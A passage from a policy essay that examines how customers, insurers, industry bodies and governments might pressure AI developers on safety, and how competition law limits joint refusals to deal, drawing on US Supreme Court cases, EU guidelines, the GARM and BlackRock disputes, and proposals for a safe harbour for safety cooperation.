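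The smelter approach suits AI because thousands of companies build products on a few developers' models, and most of those companies can't investigate how a developer trains and tests its models. A hospital could require its chatbot supplier to use only models from audited developers, just as a phone company specifies smelters. Models that anyone can download would be as hard to control as gold, because people can run them without buying anything from the developer.

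Chip factories are a less suitable place to check than smelters, although there are even fewer of them. An auditor can trace ore through a smelter's records, but TSMC's records can't show how a developer tests a model or guards it against theft.

An INPO for AI would also benefit from the small number of leading developers. But they compete much more fiercely than the nuclear utilities did, and OpenAI would be unlikely to let Google's engineers inspect its training methods. The National Commission noted a similar worry about trade secrets in offshore drilling. An AI body would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, and would have to match the developers' salaries, as INPO matches the utilities'.

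INPO's outside support would be harder to copy. Insurers have mostly excluded the largest AI risks, so a developer that left such a body would lose little valuable coverage. The compulsory mutual insurer that Trout proposes could change that by setting premiums according to inspectors' grades. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, which showed that it has the power to stop a developer. It would also have to be willing to use that power when inspectors reported serious problems.

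Without that support, an AI body might resemble Responsible Care. Developers already write their own safety frameworks, and the top three in the safety index kept their places after weakening their promises. Andrew King observes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also check compliance clearly and impartially, often through outsiders, and have a forum for writing new rules. AI would need that forum more than most industries, because new models can make last year's tests obsolete.

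Rapid change would also make the law merchant's list difficult to copy, because an audit of an AI developer can go out of date within weeks, while a trader's refusal to pay stays on the record permanently. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a developer was careless, whereas the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model always discovers who cheated. And although merchants had a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat, a bank may get excellent service from a developer that endangers strangers.

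The rule that only those who check can complain might still be useful. If contracts or insurance policies paid for AI failures only when the customer had looked up the developer's latest audit, many more customers would look it up, and developers would have more to lose from a bad audit.

A guild of AI customers would be harder to hold together. *The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League* (Works in Progress, 2025) describes how the League fell apart when technology changed and members began to defect. AI customers would be tempted to defect each time a boycotted developer released a much better model.

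Assurance contracts may suit developers better than their customers, because there are so few developers. A pledge that took effect only when every leading developer had signed would let OpenAI or Anthropic commit to slowing down without the risk of doing so alone. But if xAI or a Chinese developer refused, none of the others would be bound. Even if they all signed, each company would need proof that the others had slowed down.

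## When is a joint refusal to deal illegal or open to abuse?

A pledge that binds only if enough customers sign removes the fear of acting alone, but it is also written proof that the customers agreed. An agreement among several businesses not to deal with a target is a group boycott, which competition law may forbid. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade but leaves each company free to choose its own business partners, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Colgate* (1919). A joint refusal by ten customers can therefore be illegal even if each could legally have made the same decision separately.

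The penalties add to the fear of going first. A victim who wins in court can collect three times its losses, and can take the full amount from any one participant, who has no right to make the others contribute. If an illegal joint refusal by ten customers costs a developer $100 million, any one of them could owe $300 million.

### What the Supreme Court has allowed

American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

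In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress designers tried to stop cheap copies of their work by refusing to sell to shops that stocked them. Their guild checked on the shops and fined members who broke its rules, and more than 12,000 retailers signed up to the scheme. The Court held the boycott illegal and said it would have been illegal even if copying dresses had been against the law, because private companies had set up their own system of trial and punishment. A club of AI customers that expelled members for dealing with an unsafe developer would look rather similar.

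The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing or an explanation. The Court said the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A few hospitals that agreed on a common standard for chatbots would probably have neither, but the large cloud providers together might well have both.

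Good intentions are a weak defence. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. Better pay might have improved their clients' defence, but the Court found the boycott illegal per se because the lawyers were competitors seeking more money for themselves. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), the Court rejected a safety argument outright. The engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that a group can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

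The major exception is *Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of a Mississippi county began boycotting white merchants in 1966 to demand equal treatment, and a state court ordered them to pay $1.25 million. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott. The residents wanted civil rights rather than a commercial advantage. People who cancelled ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract are in a similar position.

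Companies that refuse to deal with an unsafe developer for the public's benefit, and against their own commercial interest, are in a legal position somewhere between that of the lawyers and that of the residents in *Claiborne*. A 1980 federal appeals court ruling helps their case. The court held that the Sherman Act did not cover a women's organisation's campaign to persuade others not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. But the Supreme Court has never extended *Claiborne* to a boycott by large corporations.

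| Who refuses the developer | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Users who cancel in protest | Protected, if the protest is peaceful and political |
| One bank that buys only from developers rated C or better | Legal |
| Ten banks that adopt the same minimum without consulting each other | Legal, but a court may look for a hidden agreement |
| Ten banks that promise each other to refuse | Open to challenge, usually under the rule of reason |
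| Three cloud providers that sell their own models and agree to refuse a rival | Probably illegal |

A published safety rating is useful because it gives ten banks the same information without any of them speaking to the others. But it doesn't make a bank confident that five others will refuse, which is what each needs most in the ten-customer game. A rating body that collected promises to refuse from the banks would risk organising an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter making the same demands, and each could see that the others had received it. The Court inferred an agreement from what the distributors did next, without direct evidence that they had promised each other anything.

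### Europe counts some benefits to outsiders

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefits, the restriction must be necessary, and some competition must remain. In 2023 the European Commission added a chapter on sustainability agreements to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The chapter defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights.

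Under the guidelines, companies can build a shared database of suppliers with good or bad practices, as long as nobody has to act on it. They can also agree on a common standard if the process is open, participation is voluntary, members may go further than the standard, outsiders have access to it, and members exchange no more sensitive information than necessary. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members' combined market share must be no more than 20 percent.

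However, the Commission counts benefits to the wider public only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who pay, and those customers' own share of the benefit must make up for the harm to them. Suppose an agreement to use only audited AI developers cost chatbot users €100 million in higher prices and prevented €1 billion of expected harm to the public. The agreement would fail the test if those users received 5 percent of the benefit, or €50 million. British guidance from the same year counts benefits to all UK consumers, but only for agreements on climate change.

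The Dutch competition authority applied this kind of reasoning in 2015, when supermarkets and poultry companies planned to stop selling the cheapest chicken. It found that the plan's improvements were worth €0.82 a kilo to consumers but would cost them €1.46, and objected to the plan. Five years later, it found that the supermarkets, acting separately, had exceeded the standard they had planned to adopt jointly.

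### What became of the advertisers' alliance

The World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to keep its members' adverts away from harmful online content. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued, alleging that members had used GARM to organise a boycott that cost it billions of dollars. The federation closed GARM the same month.

In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case because X had not shown the kind of harm that competition law exists to prevent. The ruling, quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm that represented one of the advertisers, says the only harm X described was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026) adds that X had not shown how the boycott could let other social media companies corner the market. By the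 same logic, an AI developer that sued its former customers would have to show damage to competition among developers as well as to its own sales.

GARM stayed closed after the victory. In July the federation settled with X and promised not to revive the alliance or create anything like it, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X has appealed the dismissal of its claims against the advertisers, and in August the Justice Department backed X (MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026)). The advertisers have asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling, as Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports. A coalition of AI customers could take some comfort from the ruling, but GARM's members waited 19 months for it, and their organisation closed within the first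 month.

### Banks and asset managers

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050, lasted from 2021 to October 2025. The largest American banks left around the time Donald Trump returned to office, and several big foreign banks followed. The remaining members then voted to end it as a membership organisation, although no court had ruled against it. The alliance broke up much as the threshold models would predict, with each departure making the next one easier.

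In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. The Texas Attorney General called the alleged conspiracy a "cartel to rig the coal market". A federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists what the judge accepted as plausible signs of coordination: the asset managers had joined the same climate initiatives, made parallel public commitments, talked to coal companies' managers and voted the same way on disclosure.

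Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also promised not to try to change companies' behavior on environmental and social issues by threatening to sell their shares or vote against their directors, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). Selling shares and voting against directors are the main tools of exit and voice. ESG Dive reports that Vanguard's American businesses must also stay out of investor groups with climate goals.

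BlackRock and State Street continue to fight the lawsuit. They say coal declined because demand fell, and in May 2026 they were still asking the judge to narrow the claims (Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*). The NYU centre thinks they have a strong case. But BlackRock had already cut its support for environmental and social shareholder proposals from over 40 percent in 2021 to under 2 percent in 2025. An alliance of asset managers that relaunched on the day Vanguard settled has dropped its 2050 commitment and has no top American firms as members.

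Shareholders who planned together to press AI developers, for example by voting for the same precaution at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, might face the same accusation as the owners of coal companies. In October 2026, after investigating a successful campaign to put climate-minded directors on ExxonMobil's board, the Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors that joining forces to influence a company could bring more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

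### The condition on Omnicom

In 2025 the advertising group Omnicom needed approval from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The FTC alleged that agencies had coordinated, partly through industry associations, on where not to advertise. American Action Forum's *The FTC’s DEI for Conservatives* criticises the FTC's order but explains the theory behind it, that a boycott is easier to organise when an industry has fewer companies.

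The FTC's final order of September 2025 stops Omnicom from withholding advertising because of a publisher's political views, except at the "express and individualized direction" of a client (FTC, 2025). A client can still ask for a list of publishers to avoid, but Omnicom can't share that list with other advertisers or hire an outside company to make a general one (Marketing Dive). The order also covers lists based on journalistic standards, and a monitor will check compliance for at least five years (PYMNTS). By June 2026, the six largest agency groups had all accepted settlements (MediaPost, *FTC*, 2026).

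None of this applies to AI safety ratings, but it shows where a regulator that disliked them might draw the line. Under a similar rule, a consultant could follow one hospital's instruction to avoid developers rated F, but could not apply the same list to every hospital it advised. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that the order's real purpose was to frighten agencies, and that the burden falls on advertisers, who must now give explicit instructions. Requiring explicit instructions would also weaken a rating, because a small clinic that relies on its consultant's judgement may never think to give them.

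Regulators can also target the body that issues the ratings. The FTC demanded practically all records since 2018 from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites. NewsGuard (2026) sued in February, arguing that the investigation punished its journalism and that the Omnicom order put it on a government blacklist. A judge refused to intervene early because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. The FTC dropped the investigation in April, after three more agencies had agreed not to collude in using such ratings (The Washington Times (2026)). At an October hearing on NewsGuard's appeal, the judges asked what harm the FTC's actions had caused (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

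### Contracts that rule out a boycott

A customer can also try to prevent a boycott through its contract. When Israel's government hired Google and Amazon in 2021 for its $1.2 billion Nimbus cloud project, a finance ministry lawyer said the terms did not allow the companies to shut off services under boycott pressure. Employees campaigned against the project anyway. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) cite the campaign as an example of staff using their position inside a company to contest how others use its technology.

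An AI developer could ask its cloud providers for a similar term. Even a small penalty might be enough to prevent a joint refusal. In the earlier example of two providers, a provider gets 4 if both refuse the developer and 2 if it keeps dealing while the other refuses. A penalty of 2 for refusing would reduce the 4 to 2, so neither provider would gain by refusing, even if it were certain that the other would refuse too.

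Such terms have a legitimate purpose, since a hospital or a government can't have its computers shut off whenever a campaign puts pressure on the provider. A narrower clause could bar the provider from suspending service because of public pressure but let it do so if an independent auditor found a serious danger.

### Ratings that shut out rivals

Competitors have misused safety standards before. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests for a trade association's seal of approval, that it could not get the seal, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for heaters without it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel companies tried to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of a fire-safety code by recruiting 230 people to join the association that wrote it and paying for them to attend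 its annual meeting. Members voted 394 to 390 against the pipes, and the Court held that competition law applied to what the steel companies had done.

AI standards offer similar opportunities. A $10 million audit would cost OpenAI about 0.02 percent of its annual revenue, but would cost a start-up with $100 million in annual sales a tenth of its revenue. If an industry body gives each large developer a seat on its board, those developers can vote on what their smaller rivals must do.

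Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are especially vulnerable to abuse of a joint refusal to deal. A rating that rewards protecting model weights from theft will penalize them for publishing theirs. There are legitimate reasons to do so, because nobody can recall a published model or cut off a dangerous user. But companies that sell access to closed models would also gain if free ones disappeared. A fairer criterion would measure how much harm a particular model could do once released, so that a small, harmless open model would not fail along with a dangerous one.

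A hearing before punishment would help expose rigged or mistaken ratings. The Supreme Court came close to requiring one in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), after the exchange cut off two securities dealers' private telephone lines to its members without telling them why. The Court later made clear in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that the lack of a hearing doesn't by itself make an expulsion illegal. An AI developer may therefore have no legal right to respond before it loses its customers over a mistaken grade. Rating bodies could offer a hearing voluntarily, by showing developers the evidence and publishing their replies. If the danger were urgent, a single supplier could still stop dealing with a developer at once, since it needs nobody's agreement.

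### Government blacklists

A government can order a refusal to deal that companies could not legally arrange among themselves. *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (Packin and Jabotinsky) distinguishes blacklisting for breaking the law from blacklisting on moral or ethical grounds. Blacklisting on moral or ethical grounds is easier to abuse, because a company can't look up in advance how to stay off the list.

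Texas blacklisted BlackRock for supposedly taking part in a boycott of fossil fuels, under a 2021 law that bars state bodies from contracts with companies that divest from them. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes the company's long effort to regain favour, which included a $30 million gift to train electricians after the state had already delisted it. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic likewise punished a developer for limits it wanted to keep.

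Officials can also pressure business partners without any formal list. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials can't coerce companies into punishing speech for them. An official who threatened cloud providers until they dropped an AI developer over its public statements could face the same objection. An official who acted on evidence of poor security would have a stronger defense.

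Blacklists work less well against software that anyone can run, including AI models that people have already downloaded. In 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the trail of cryptocurrency payments, for allegedly helping to launder more than $7 billion. Packin and Jabotinsky cite a report that the service processed over $2 million the next day. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had no power to blacklist the self-running code, and the Treasury had lifted the listing by the following spring.

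### Should safety cooperation get a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions. Supporters of one for AI point out that companies may avoid even harmless cooperation when they can't predict how a court will see it. *AI & Antitrust* (Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, 2021) found that several forms of cooperation that safety researchers recommend could conflict with competition law. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) raised the problem again. It proposes that developers stop certain work together when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities, but a competition lawyer would see an agreement between rivals to delay their products as a restriction of output.

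American law already has partial models. Companies that register a joint research project under a 1984 statute are judged under the rule of reason and pay only single damages if they lose. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. Developers could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue, though a favourable reply wouldn't stop a competitor or a state from suing.

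Critics answer that companies allowed to cooperate on safety may agree to do less of it. The best evidence comes from the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen. They held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and used them to agree not to clean it better than the law required, though they had the technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. It did not fine Daimler, which had reported the arrangement.

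Two theoretical models give the critics some support. Maarten Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel, in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017), modelled firms whose customers value sustainable products. When the firms coordinated their investments in sustainability, they invested less, because each no longer had to outdo the others. In Tsoy's model of AI safety, competing client firms likewise aim for more safety than a cartel would. But both models concern qualities that customers pay for. Competition does much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, so an agreement that weakened competition would reduce their protection less.

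That difference suggests a narrow safe harbour. It could protect developers who share reports of accidents, warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, or set a minimum standard that each may exceed. It could exclude any discussion of prices and any ceiling on safety, admit open-weight developers on equal terms, and expire unless legislators renewed it. It would not have protected the carmakers, because they agreed on a ceiling.

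Protecting joint refusals to deal would be riskier, since a mistaken or self-serving boycott could destroy a company before anyone corrected it. If a law set the minimum standard directly, cloud providers would not need an agreement. Each could refuse a developer that failed the standard because the law required it, without asking what the others planned to do.
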